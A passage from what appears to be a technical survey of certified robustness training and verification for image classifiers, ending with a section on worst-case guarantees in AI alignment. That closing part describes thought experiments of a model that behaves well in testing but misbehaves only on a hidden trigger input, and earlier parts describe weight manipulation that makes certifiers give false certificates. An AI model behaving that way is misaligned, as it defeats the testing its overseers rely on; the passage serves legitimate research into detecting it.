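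Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), three of the four researchers behind the critique, have since tried to make one system perform well across radii. Their *Dual Randomized Smoothing* uses one smoothed classifier to choose the noise level for each image and another to label the image. The certified radius is the smaller of the distance within which the choice of noise level can't change and the distance within which the label can't. They report certified accuracy at each radius as their main result. On CIFAR-10, their system certifies 34.15% of images at a radius of 0.75, compared with 28.46% for the best earlier method of this kind. It is less accurate on unmodified images, at 70.53% against 76.51%.

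No one appears to have published a defence of ACR against the criticism, but some researchers still use it. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write that ACR "indicates the overall robustness across the entire test set" and report a record 2.886 on MNIST. They also report certified accuracy at each radius, and this reveals a weakness that the average hides. At a radius of 0.25, none of their networks exceeds 95.4%, while SmoothMix reaches 99.0%.

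The guarantee itself can also be an average over images. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the computation by training a second network to predict p in a single pass. It subtracts a safety margin, calculated from held-out images, before applying the radius formula. The guarantee holds with high probability for an image drawn at random, so its failures could be concentrated in one class. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues instead limits the chance of an error to 0.1% for each image separately.

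## Training losses that give up soundness and verify afterwards

Most leading certified training methods since 2022 minimise a computable surrogate for the worst-case loss instead of a sound upper bound on it. The surrogate may be above or below the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss doesn't imply robustness, and the methods rely on a complete verifier to prove robustness after training. This approach is the field's main safeguard against the harm from loose bounds, because a network no longer has to give up useful cancellation just to keep its intervals narrow.

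### Why the certificates stay valid

The verifier certifies the finished network by computing sound bounds from its weights, an input image and ε. It doesn't use the training loss, so a bad loss can reduce the number of images certified but can't make a certificate false.

In *Expressive Losses*, De Palma and colleagues measured how much of the certification is left to the verifier after training. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each of three verifiers could certify on networks trained with MTL-IBP.

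| Verifier | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 0.00% | 34.64% |
| Better of IBP and CROWN | 51.35% | 34.64% |
| Branch and bound, up to 30 minutes per image | 63.24% | 35.44% |

At a radius of 2/255, IBP supplies none of the proofs, and the best weight on the IBP loss was 0.4%. At the larger radius, IBP supplies nearly all of the proofs, and the best weight was 50%.

### SABR: a small box around an attack

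Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, introduced SABR, which applies IBP to a small part of the perturbation ball. For each training picture x it takes three steps:

1. Run a PGD attack and keep the point x* with the highest loss.
2. Set a box radius τ = λε, with λ between 0 and 1, and clip x* so that no pixel differs from x by more than ε − τ. A box of radius τ around the clipped point then fits inside the ball.
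3. Propagate this box with IBP and compute the cross-entropy from the resulting limits.

The small ReLU network from the first section has a true worst-case loss of 0.31 and an IBP loss of 1.31. Suppose λ = 0.1 and the attack finds the worst point, x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. Clipping moves x₁ to 0.9, the upper bound on the wrong class's score over the box is 2.2, and the loss is 0.37, slightly above the true value. If the attack stops halfway, at x₁ = 0.5, the bound is 1.4 and the loss is 0.18, well below the true value. Müller and colleagues say that their loss is not, in general, a sound bound.

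They explain the method's success by splitting the loss in two. Over the small box, IBP puts the lead of wrong class i over the true class in an interval with centre cᵢ and radius rᵢ, so

L = ln(1 + Σ exp(cᵢ + rᵢ))

The accuracy term, cᵢ, is the wrong class's lead at the centre of the box, which is negative if the network classifies that point correctly. The robustness term, rᵢ, bounds how much that lead can grow elsewhere in the box. In the example with the successful attack, c is 1.8 − 3 = −1.2 and r is 0.4. The two terms usually conflict, because lowering r makes the network ignore fine detail that would help it classify. A smaller box lowers r directly, which leaves training freer to improve c.

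This reading of c is exact only if no ReLU is unstable, meaning that it can switch on or off within the box. When IBP runs over the example's whole ball, both ReLUs are unstable, and the centre of the interval for y is 2, although y is 0 at the centre of the ball. Unstable ReLUs are rare after certified training.

Shrinking the input box also shrinks the output box more than proportionally, so an input box a tenth as wide gives an output box less than a tenth as wide. Müller and colleagues found that most linear and convolutional layers enlarge a box by a factor of 10 to 100, whatever its size. A ReLU layer, however, multiplies the average radius of a very small box by the share of active neurons, and that of a very large box by about one half. Trained networks have more inactive than active neurons, and the paper proves that if the centres of the boxes lean towards negative values in this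 way, the average radius after the ReLUs grows faster than the radius before them.

### TAPS: intervals first, then an attack

*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAPS, which keeps the whole ball but stops the interval calculation partway through the network. IBP propagates the ball through the early layers to get a box of possible hidden values. A PGD attack then searches this box for the values that produce the worst output from the remaining layers.

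The box raises the loss because it contains hidden values that no real input produces, while the attack may lower the loss by missing the worst point. A perfect attack would give a sound bound, since the box contains every true hidden value. The same holds for SABR, because its small box would then contain the worst input.

TAPS runs a separate attack for each wrong class because a single attack on the cross-entropy can settle on a point where several wrong classes score almost as high as the correct one, and miss a point where one of them scores higher. The search doesn't itself provide a gradient with respect to the edges of the box, so Mao and colleagues define an artificial one, which is largest for the edge nearest the point that the attack found. Without it, the early layers would get no training signal to produce better boxes.

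A sound bound remains in the training objective, as a factor:

L = (TAPS loss) × (IBP loss)

The product of the TAPS and IBP losses is small if either loss is small, so only one of them needs to be small for each image. By default, Mao and colleagues give the gradient term that lowers the TAPS loss five times the weight of the term that lowers the IBP loss. The same paper introduces STAPS, which starts from SABR's small box instead of the whole ball. This spreads the reduction in regularization more evenly across the layers, because TAPS alone reduces it only in the later ones.

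On a small three-layer network, SABR's average error in approximating the worst-case loss was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was about a fifth of SABR's. Clean and certified accuracy both rose from IBP to SABR to TAPS. Mao and colleagues concluded that the core task of certified training is to approximate the worst-case loss precisely while keeping the loss easy to minimise.

### MTL-IBP: a weighted sum

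MTL-IBP makes no attempt at precision. It computes the attack loss and the IBP loss separately and adds them with a fixed weight α:

L = (1 − α) · (attack loss) + α · (IBP loss)

With an attack loss of 0.5, an IBP loss of 20 and α = 0.01, the combined loss is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.695. The true worst-case loss could be anywhere between 0.5 and 20. The IBP loss has only 1% of the weight but contributes 29% of the total, so training still tends to narrow the intervals, though far less than under pure IBP.

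De Palma and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the attack with IBP. CC-IBP averages the score differences before applying the cross-entropy formula, and Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the two losses. For the same numbers and two classes, CC-IBP gives about 0.585 and Exp-IBP about 0.519. De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if changing a single parameter moves the loss continuously from the attack loss to the IBP loss, staying between the two. SABR is also expressive, with λ as the parameter.

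De Palma and colleagues argue that this adjustability matters more than the particular formula. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, Müller and colleagues had reported 28.85% clean and 20.46% certified accuracy for SABR with λ = 0.4. De Palma and colleagues reduced λ to 0.01, strengthened the penalty on large weights and reached 38.68% and 25.85%, close to the results of their own three losses. The simple losses also take less time to train with. MTL-IBP took about five hours on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with a reported 39 hours for STAPS on different hardware.

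### How a low loss can mislead

The second section showed that minimising a sound bound can cost at most the slack of the best network, while minimising an attack loss has no such limit. MTL-IBP lies in between. If o is the amount by which the attack underestimates the worst-case loss R, and g is the slack, its loss equals R − (1 − α)o + αg. The earlier derivation then gives

R(chosen) ≤ R(best) + α · g(best) + (1 − α) · o(chosen)

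The harm from slack shrinks by the factor α, but the limit again depends on how well the attack finds the chosen network's bad inputs. The three invented networks of the second section illustrate both effects. A has the lowest worst-case loss (0.30) but a loose bound, B has a higher worst-case loss (0.50) and a tight bound, and C has the highest (5.00), but the attack misses its bad inputs.

| α | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of C | Selected |
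|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.15 | C |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.61 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 2.65 | B |

Training finds the most robust network only for α between about 0.04 and 0.35. Below that range it goes wrong in the same way as adversarial training, and above it in the same way as IBP. Verification afterwards would reveal the problem with C by failing to certify it, but someone would then have to train again with a different α.

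MTL-IBP still gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which can never exceed the training loss divided by α. A network that assigns equal probability to each of ten classes has a loss of 2.30, so at α = 0.01 the network that minimizes the training loss has an average worst-case loss of at most 230. That bound is far too high to be useful, but SABR's loss gives no comparable bound because it evaluates the network only inside the small box.

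### Where certifiability vanishes

If the IBP part of the loss is too weak, a verifier can prove little about the trained network. Melis and colleagues reduced the IBP weight in eight steps from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, using a method described below. As the weight fell, clean accuracy and attack accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply. At a weight of zero, the remaining loss is close to that of adversarial training. De Palma ran a complete verifier on such a network at 2/255 and certified 1.2% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images, although the network's attack accuracy was 73.26%.

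The drop may only mean that the networks became harder to verify, since their attack accuracy was still rising.

*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* shows that the architecture can matter as much as the weight. De Palma and colleagues used a deeper, 18-layer network and a short training schedule of 30 passes through the data, both common in adversarial training research. They tuned each loss to maximise the share of CIFAR-10 images that IBP could certify at 8/255. That share stayed close to zero with MTL-IBP but reached almost 20% with Exp-IBP.

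The deep network's IBP loss before training was more than 10¹⁰ times that of the seven-layer CNN7. In a weighted sum, an IBP loss that large dominates the attack loss unless α is tiny, and with such a small α, the IBP loss has almost no influence once it has fallen. Exp-IBP instead raises the IBP loss to a small power, so at α = 0.01 a factor of 10¹⁰ multiplies the total loss by only about 1.26. The losses behave much more similarly on shallow networks, where special starting weights keep the boxes small.

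The same study found that adding the IBP loss caused catastrophic overfitting in one case. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the deep network trained on a noisy single-step attack showed no catastrophic overfitting at any radius tested, but it did at 12/255 when MTL-IBP was added. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to MTL-IBP's extreme sensitivity on deep networks, where it did not reduce the IBP loss enough.

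Other zeros in the study should be interpreted more cautiously. On CNN7 at 8/255, an Exp-IBP network tuned for attack accuracy reached 38.44% under attack, and IBP certified none of its images. But no complete verifier checked that network, and the MTL-IBP network at the start of this section also scored zero with IBP. At 16/255, with a weight tuned at a larger radius, IBP certified 20.55% of images on average, and attack accuracy was 20.72%.

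### Whether a closer approximation gives a better network

The reasoning behind SABR and TAPS suggests choosing the surrogate closest to the worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues tested this in *Expressive Losses*. They set aside the last fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained CNN7 on the rest. They used three methods, CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, and tried five values of the parameter for each method at each of two radii.

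As a practical substitute for the true worst-case loss, they computed a loss from the bounds that branch and bound produced after running for 15 seconds on each score difference, for 100 of the reserved images. They compared this verifier's loss with the training loss for every network. They defined the best network as the one with the lowest sum of ordinary loss and verifier's loss.

The best network was usually not the one whose training loss was closest to the verifier's. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the better training losses were higher than the verifier's loss, and at 8/255 they were lower. De Palma and colleagues then retrained on all the training images with the parameter each criterion had picked, and measured accuracy on the test set.

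| Radius and loss | Clean, best sum of losses | Certified, best sum of losses | Clean, closest approximation | Certified, closest approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, CC-IBP | 79.95% | 63.70% | 81.93% | 61.12% |
| 2/255, MTL-IBP | 79.26% | 63.33% | 79.86% | 62.43% |
| 2/255, SABR | 79.69% | 63.33% | 81.48% | 60.01% |
| 8/255, CC-IBP | 53.62% | 35.11% | 51.45% | 35.29% |
| 8/255, MTL-IBP | 57.15% | 33.84% | 57.15% | 33.84% |
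| 8/255, SABR | 57.23% | 33.47% | 51.95% | 35.01% |

The closest approximation never gave the highest sum of clean and certified accuracy outright, and it tied once, when both criteria picked the same network. Some margins are small, at 0.3 points for MTL-IBP and 0.6 for CC-IBP at 2/255, and each figure comes from a single run. The result also depends on how much a user values each kind of accuracy. At 8/255, the closest approximation gave SABR 1.5 points more certified accuracy but 5.3 points less clean accuracy.

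The evidence is firmer at 2/255, where the winning training losses were above the verifier's loss. The verifier's loss is itself an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, so the winning losses were even further above the true loss and approximated both poorly. At 8/255 the winning losses were below the verifier's loss, so they could have been closer to the true loss than to the verifier's.

Closeness of approximation is another proxy that can fail when researchers select for it. It describes a loss's value on networks that are already trained, but the quality of those networks depends on where the loss's gradient led during training. A loss that overestimates the worst-case loss can be useful at a small radius because it also makes the network easier to verify, which the worst-case loss alone doesn't reward. SABR's results suggest the same. In the 2/255 runs above, the attack and the box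 came from a ball of radius 4.2/255, and the box's radius was at most 1% of that, so the box could lie entirely outside the ball that the certificates cover. SABR still did as well as MTL-IBP. De Palma and colleagues note that this is hard to reconcile with the original explanation that the box works because it contains the worst input.

It is safer to train with several weights and compare the finished networks with a verifier on reserved images. This takes more computation but seems to lose little accuracy. When De Palma and colleagues instead tuned CC-IBP on the test images, as most of the field does, they got 80.09% clean and 63.78% certified accuracy, almost the same as in the first row of the table.

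### Simpler safeguards

An early method by Gowal and colleagues combined the IBP loss with the loss on the unmodified image, which requires no attack. De Palma and colleagues tried this in their own losses, raising α to keep the networks verifiable. At 2/255, MTL-IBP with the clean loss reached 36.09% certified accuracy, compared with 63.24% with an eight-step attack, and its clean accuracy was only 1.1 points higher. At 8/255, the clean-loss version came much closer, with 55.62% clean and 33.62% certified accuracy, compared with 53.35% and 35.44% for a single-step attack. Since a single-step attack adds only about 15% to the training time at 2/255, there is little reason to omit the attack.

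**Gradual growth of ε.** Training on the full ball from the start makes the boxes grow extremely large. At ε = 2/255, De Palma and colleagues train for one epoch on the ordinary loss, raise ε from zero to its target over the next 80, and train for 79 more at the target. During the first two stages, they add penalties that discourage very large boxes and keep active and inactive neurons in balance. The 18-layer experiments omitted these precautions, and pure IBP training could not be used there, both for this reason and because of the network's depth.

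**Training at a larger ε.** Training a network on a larger ball than the one used for certification gives it some margin. On MNIST, the usual training radius is 0.2 for certificates at 0.1, and 0.4 for certificates at 0.3. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues enlarged only the attack's ball, to 4.2/255, and computed the IBP bounds at 2/255. This strengthens the attack part of the loss without widening the intervals.

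On MNIST, the safeguard of training at a larger radius than the one certified can make a different problem worse. Most balls of radius 0.4 contain images that people would read as a different digit, and training at that radius teaches the network to ignore such changes, even if the certificates extend only to 0.3.

### Learning from a robust teacher

The two distillation methods from 2026 use an adversarially trained network as the teacher of a certified student with the same architecture.

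De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a term to the CC-IBP loss that pulls the student's features (the inputs to the last linear layer) towards the teacher's features for the unmodified image. Like CC-IBP, this term mixes the student's features under attack with their IBP bounds, using the same α, and penalises whichever end of the resulting range is further from the teacher's features. The table shows averages over six runs.

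| Benchmark | Clean, CC-IBP | Clean, CC-Dist | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 81.59% | 63.51% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 55.18% | 34.89% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45% | 27.61% |
| Reduced ImageNet, 1/255 | 26.41% | 28.62% | 13.56% | 14.12% |

The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap for any of these gains except certified accuracy at 8/255.

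Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, keeps the IBP loss from MTL-IBP and changes only the adversarial loss. It trains the student to match, on the attacked image, the teacher's probabilities for the original image. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the true class's logit margin grows, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. For example, if the teacher gives 80% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", the ideal logit margin between them is ln 8, or about 2.1. The adversarial loss is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT does not meet even the looser condition that De Palma and colleagues called expressivity.

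The attacked images are essential. A CIFAR-10 student that copied the teacher only on unmodified images, with no IBP term, had 30.72% accuracy under attack at 2/255, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. At 8/255, the student's accuracy was 0.52%, compared with the teacher's 42.48%.

Melis and colleagues also compared the two methods with the same teachers, training code and verifier.

| Benchmark | Method | Clean | Attack | Certified |
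|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.49% | 36.46% | 35.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 54.32% | 35.69% | 34.55% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 41.38% | 30.68% | 27.68% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.79% | 32.66% | 23.57% |

AD-CERT leads CC-Dist by 5.4 points in certified accuracy at 2/255, probably because the CC-Dist network in this comparison was harder to verify rather than less robust. CC-Dist has higher accuracy under attack, and the verifier left about 10% of its images undecided, compared with 3% for AD-CERT. The comparison also used settings chosen for AD-CERT, and De Palma's own runs of CC-Dist certified 64.43%. A different teacher or more tuning would probably close much of the gap.

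Neither method helps much at a radius of 8/255. AD-CERT's best student there has 53.69% clean accuracy, almost 20 points below its teacher's, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius.

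## Checking a certified network with measures it was not trained on

Each certified training method can produce a range of networks, because its settings determine how much clean accuracy it gives up for provable robustness. Published comparisons usually show one network per method, and the choice of that network can determine which method looks better. A fair evaluation therefore needs measures that neither training nor tuning has optimized.

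### One configuration or a whole front

According to Kaulen and colleagues, some researchers tune for certified accuracy alone and others for the sum of clean and certified accuracy, but most publications don't disclose the goal.

Tuning for certified accuracy alone favors settings that sacrifice clean accuracy, because misclassifying an image that the network could never be certified on doesn't lower the score. For CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best previously published result was 71.52% clean and 53.97% certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues, who tuned for certified accuracy, reached 67.60% and 57.11%. Certified accuracy rose by 3.1 points, but clean accuracy fell by 3.9, which makes the network worse for a user whose images are mostly unmodified.

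A Pareto front makes it unnecessary to decide which of the two networks is better. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) defines dominance for any set of goals. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and strictly better on at least one. The front is the set of configurations that no other configuration dominates. Neither CROWN-IBP network dominates the other, so both could be on the front, and users can pick the one that suits them. If the fronts of two methods cross, each method is better for some users.

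A Pareto front compares networks only on the measures it plots. A network on the front for clean and certified accuracy can still fail on one class of images or on everything outside the perturbation ball.

### How much of the progress was tuning

Kaulen and colleagues computed such fronts for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP on the standard seven-layer network, CNN7. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next configuration. The search covered settings that earlier studies had often fixed, such as the length of the early training stages and the weight on the ordinary loss. They ran each 100-configuration search with three random seeds and merged the results. To avoid wasting trials on extreme networks, they required at least 60% clean and 40% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 40% and 25% at 8/255.

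Running a complete verifier on every trial would have taken too much computation. The search instead counted the images that IBP, CROWN-IBP or CROWN could certify. Only configurations on the resulting front went to a complete verifier, which had up to 1,000 seconds per image. The fast count is another proxy, and it favours networks that are easy to verify. For the MTL-IBP network in the previous section, certified accuracy at 2/255 was about 12 points lower with such fast verifiers than with branch and bound. The search may therefore have discarded some robust networks before complete verification.

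Even so, the new fronts dominated nearly all earlier published results. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6 points of clean accuracy over the best published figure, and SABR gained more than one point on both measures. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP gained about two points on both. Kaulen and colleagues trace much of the older methods' improvement to gradually shifting from the ordinary loss to the IBP loss. Gowal and colleagues had done this in 2018, but later researchers dropped it as unnecessary.

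Progress at 8/255 has stalled. All four methods, including plain IBP, contribute to the combined front at this radius. IBP and CROWN-IBP do best where clean accuracy is high, and SABR and MTL-IBP do best where certified accuracy is high, but the differences are modest throughout. In *CTBENCH*, MTL-IBP had 5.8 points more clean accuracy than IBP at 8/255, with almost the same certified accuracy. Much of that lead apparently came from the settings chosen for IBP.

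Mao and colleagues had already found a similar effect on MNIST at ε = 0.3. In the earlier literature, IBP failed to certify 6.90% of images and the best newer methods 6.38%, so IBP's error was 8.15% higher in relative terms. After Mao and colleagues tuned every method, the errors were 6.20% and 6.05%, a relative difference of 2.48%, or 15 images out of 10,000. Tuned IBP also has a lower error than those originally published for the newer methods.

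Better settings accounted for only part of the improvement. Mao and colleagues also found faults in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values using averages over a group of training images. Some programs updated these averages incorrectly when they split a group into parts, and others changed them more than once per weight update. Networks trained with published settings also often overfitted, and stronger penalties on large weights reduced this.

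At small radii, the newer methods keep most of their advantage. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP led IBP in certified accuracy by 10.4 points in the literature and by 8.4 points after tuning.

### Tuning on the test images

Most researchers choose settings by their results on the test set, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main study to keep their results comparable. To measure the effect of this choice, they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a random fifth of the training images as a validation set, then evaluated the chosen networks on the test set. The resulting fronts were always strictly worse than those tuned on the test set.

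This is regressional Goodhart, since choosing the highest score also selects for luck. On 10,000 images, a certified accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. If 300 equally good configurations had independent errors, the highest-scoring one would score more than a point above its true accuracy. The real effect should be smaller, because certified networks tend to fail on the same images. Setting aside a fifth of the images also leaves fewer for training, so luck may not explain the whole difference.

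As the previous section described, De Palma and colleagues lost almost nothing by tuning CC-IBP on reserved images. They compared only five values of one parameter, so they were less likely to choose a setting that did well by chance than if they had run 300 trials over many settings. They also retrained on all the training images afterwards.

The fronts of Kaulen and colleagues are therefore more reliable for comparing methods than for predicting accuracy on new images. All four methods had the same number of trials, so each had a similar chance of a lucky result.

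### A check outside the training loop

A complete verifier is a useful final check because it computes its own bounds from the finished weights. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, require a similar separation between training and verification for neural networks that control physical systems. They accept a trained controller only if a separate mathematical test proves that the controlled system is stable or keeps its running cost below a limit, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the optimiser that found the controller. They recommend describing results without such a test as simulation evidence, not as a certificate.

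If a controller fails the test, their procedure allows retraining with a penalty based on how badly it failed. The test then becomes a training target too, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a sound test can't pass a bad controller, however many times it is retrained. Retraining a network until an attack fails gives no such guarantee, because it may only stop the attack from finding the network's weaknesses without removing them.

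An unsound check is therefore good evidence only if developers do not use it for training or tuning. This applies to attacks, accuracy on corrupted images, and agreement with human labels.

### Cheap verification or more verification

The final check is slow. On the six certified networks that Ladner and colleagues report, the 2,994 questions that α,β-CROWN left undecided took more than 830 hours of machine time, at 1,000 seconds each. Almost half of them came from one network, the wider CIFAR-10 network for 2/255. The benchmark's proposer, Konstantin Kaulen, calls complete verification a major bottleneck, since better training has limited practical value if establishing the guarantees takes too much computation.

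Kaulen and colleagues conclude that training should aim for networks that can be verified quickly. They object to certifying a few more images by allowing ever longer verification times, partly because this restricts the research to groups with large computers. Their main evidence is that shorter time limits hardly change how methods compare. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged. At 2/255, it reduced the total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds.

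The argument for using more compute on verification is that training a network to have tight intervals lowers its accuracy, since the best certified networks at 2/255 are ones that IBP alone can't verify.

Lipschitz-based certification needs very little computation, and its results give some idea of what may be lost with such methods. It computes a single limit on how fast a network's scores can change as the input changes, then checks whether the winning score leads by enough. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), this takes a few milliseconds per image on a laptop. But the CIFAR-10 network, which was trained for this kind of certificate, has a clean accuracy of 57.74% and a certified accuracy of 35.95% at a Euclidean radius of 0.141. About a fifth of the test images are neither certified nor successfully attacked, which suggests that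 the limit is loose. This network is fully connected and the norm is different, so these figures can't be compared directly with those for CNN7.

The finding about time limits is good evidence for using shorter limits to compare networks, but weaker evidence for making fast verification a goal of training. The fronts contained only networks that had already done well with fast, incomplete verifiers, so few of them would have benefited from a long search. A short limit could miss a network like the wider competition network, which has higher clean accuracy than the narrower one (85.37% against 83.54%) and, because so many of its images remain undecided, may also be more robust. Training for fast proofs would also bring back some of the pressure to restrict the weights.

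How much time to spend on verification depends on its purpose. A developer who assesses a network once, before release, can spend weeks on it, but a system that must certify each new input can't. Faster verifiers would help in both cases, and Kaulen's benchmark is meant to encourage their development. It consists of 60 questions about the six networks, 36 of which either took α,β-CROWN more than 100 seconds or remained undecided.

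### When the verifier is wrong

An independent verifier is only useful if its proofs are correct. Developers have usually checked this by comparing tools, which exposes a wrong proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every question in one benchmark, and no other tool could refute any of them. The organisers later found that the results were unsound because of problems with an external solver.

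To test verifiers, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 small networks to misclassify particular points while resisting attacks everywhere else, producing 206 counterexamples that strong attacks could not find. Because each test case has a known counterexample, any claimed proof of robustness for it must be wrong. The test exposed errors in three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou.

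The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a library that both tools use to compute bounds. The library relied on a false assumption about average pooling layers, which average neighbouring values, and returned unsound bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the error. Because two tools that agree may share a mistake, a second verifier is a better check if it uses different code. Zhou and colleagues found no errors in any tool on ordinary convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks, the kinds closest to those in certified training research.

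The competitions have adopted tests of this kind. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every question in that year's version of SoundnessBench had a counterexample. The 2026 competition also included 100 logic puzzles with known answers, rewritten as questions about networks. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing lowers the expected score. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

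Rounding is harder to deal with, because it can invalidate a proof even when the verifier has no bugs. Most verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, ignore it. Murray tested a certifier formally proved correct for exact arithmetic. On three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the standard radii, a search for wrong answers near the certified test images found none, because rounding errors were tiny and most images were certified by a comfortable margin.

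The danger is greater if the network comes from someone with a reason to cheat. Murray shows that a person who controls the weights can make the same certifier issue false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii, with little loss of accuracy. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, report more generally that a proof about a network in exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network, whose results depend on the order and precision of its operations. They made every verifier they tested give wrong results. Unlike ordinary certified training, these attacks involve a second party who deliberately exploits the check, which makes them the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law.

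Murray also built a certifier that allows for rounding. Certified accuracy fell only slightly on five of six networks. On MNIST it fell from 95.40% to 95.17%, but on CIFAR-10 it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%. Measuring the network's rounding errors in higher precision before deployment raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%.

Cullen and colleagues recommend that researchers develop certification software in the open, with systematic checks of both code and proofs, as developers of privacy software already do. They also want publications to state how much time, memory and parallel computation each certificate needs, so users can judge whether a method suits them.

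### Reading the results for one network

The narrower CIFAR-10 network from the 2026 competition, trained with MTL-IBP for ε = 2/255, illustrates how to read such results. Ladner and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 83.54%, a certified accuracy of 66.04% and 6.58% of images undecided. An image that the network misclassifies without any change is its own counterexample, so these three figures account for all 10,000 test images.

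| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong on the unmodified image | 1,646 |
| Right on the unmodified image, wrong somewhere in the ball | 1,092 |
| Undecided after 1,000 seconds | 658 |
| Certified | 6,604 |

**Clean accuracy** rules out trivial robustness, since a network that always gives the same answer would be right on only 10% of these images. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 91.27% in *CTBENCH*, about 7.7 points higher than this network.

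The certified accuracy of 66.04% is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, provided the verifier is correct. Adding the undecided share gives an upper bound of 72.62%. Without that share or an attack accuracy, the only known upper bound would be the clean accuracy.

The tuning procedure affects how well these numbers carry over to new images. Chance alone makes the certified accuracy uncertain by about 0.9 points either way. If the developers also used the test images to choose settings, the reported figure is probably too high, so it helps to know which images they used for tuning and how many configurations they tried.

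**Other points on the front** show whether a better choice was available. This network dominates the MTL-IBP network in *CTBENCH*. It also beats the published results of both distillation methods in the previous section, which reached at most 81.59% clean and 65.20% certified accuracy, though those methods might improve just as much with similar tuning. The wider competition network has higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy, so neither dominates the other.

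Results for each class show whether failures are concentrated in a few classes. The test set has 1,000 images per class, and 3,396 images have no certificate, so every image in three classes could lack one without changing the average. For a classifier certified by randomised smoothing, a reader should also ask for the distribution of p.

Attacking the certified images on the deployed software and hardware can expose a faulty proof, and even one faulty proof would cast doubt on the other certificates. At larger radii, such as 0.3 on MNIST, people should also check whether the correct label stays the same throughout the ball.

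**Verification time** matters to anyone who needs certificates for new images. The certified accuracy of 66.04% was measured with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, so a user who has only one second per image needs to know how many of the 6,604 proofs finished within that time.

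## Worst-case training in proposals for AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, worry that a model could behave well in training and testing but do something catastrophic on a rare input. Some want general AI systems to have guarantees like those that certified training gives image classifiers. Like certified training, their proposals use a measure of worst-case behaviour as a training target, but the measure is usually an estimate rather than a proven bound.

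### Why good average behaviour is not enough

Ordinary testing says little about rare failures in a system that will handle far more inputs than its developers can test. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, gives a simple calculation. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably on n inputs, future inputs come from the same source, and every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand. The probability of at least one failure in the next m inputs is then

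m / (m + n + 1)

After a million tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next million uses is about 50%. Reducing that chance to 1% would take 99 million tests without a failure.

The calculation fails if the model can tell testing from real use. In a thought experiment by Paul Christiano, a model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Developers can't put the factors into a training input, but somebody may publish them later. In another thought experiment, from Hubinger, the model waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Although RSA-2048 was known to have factors, in 2019 nobody could show that such a proof existed, so an adversary couldn't establish that any input would make the model misbehave.

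### Christiano's case for adversarial training and verification

In 2018 Christiano argued that worst-case guarantees might be achievable if they covered only malign failures, in which a model uses its abilities to do harm, and not ordinary mistakes. Adversarial training is the obvious starting point, but some failures will always be too hard to find. For example, if finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, the 20th takes about 12 days and the 30th takes about 34 years.

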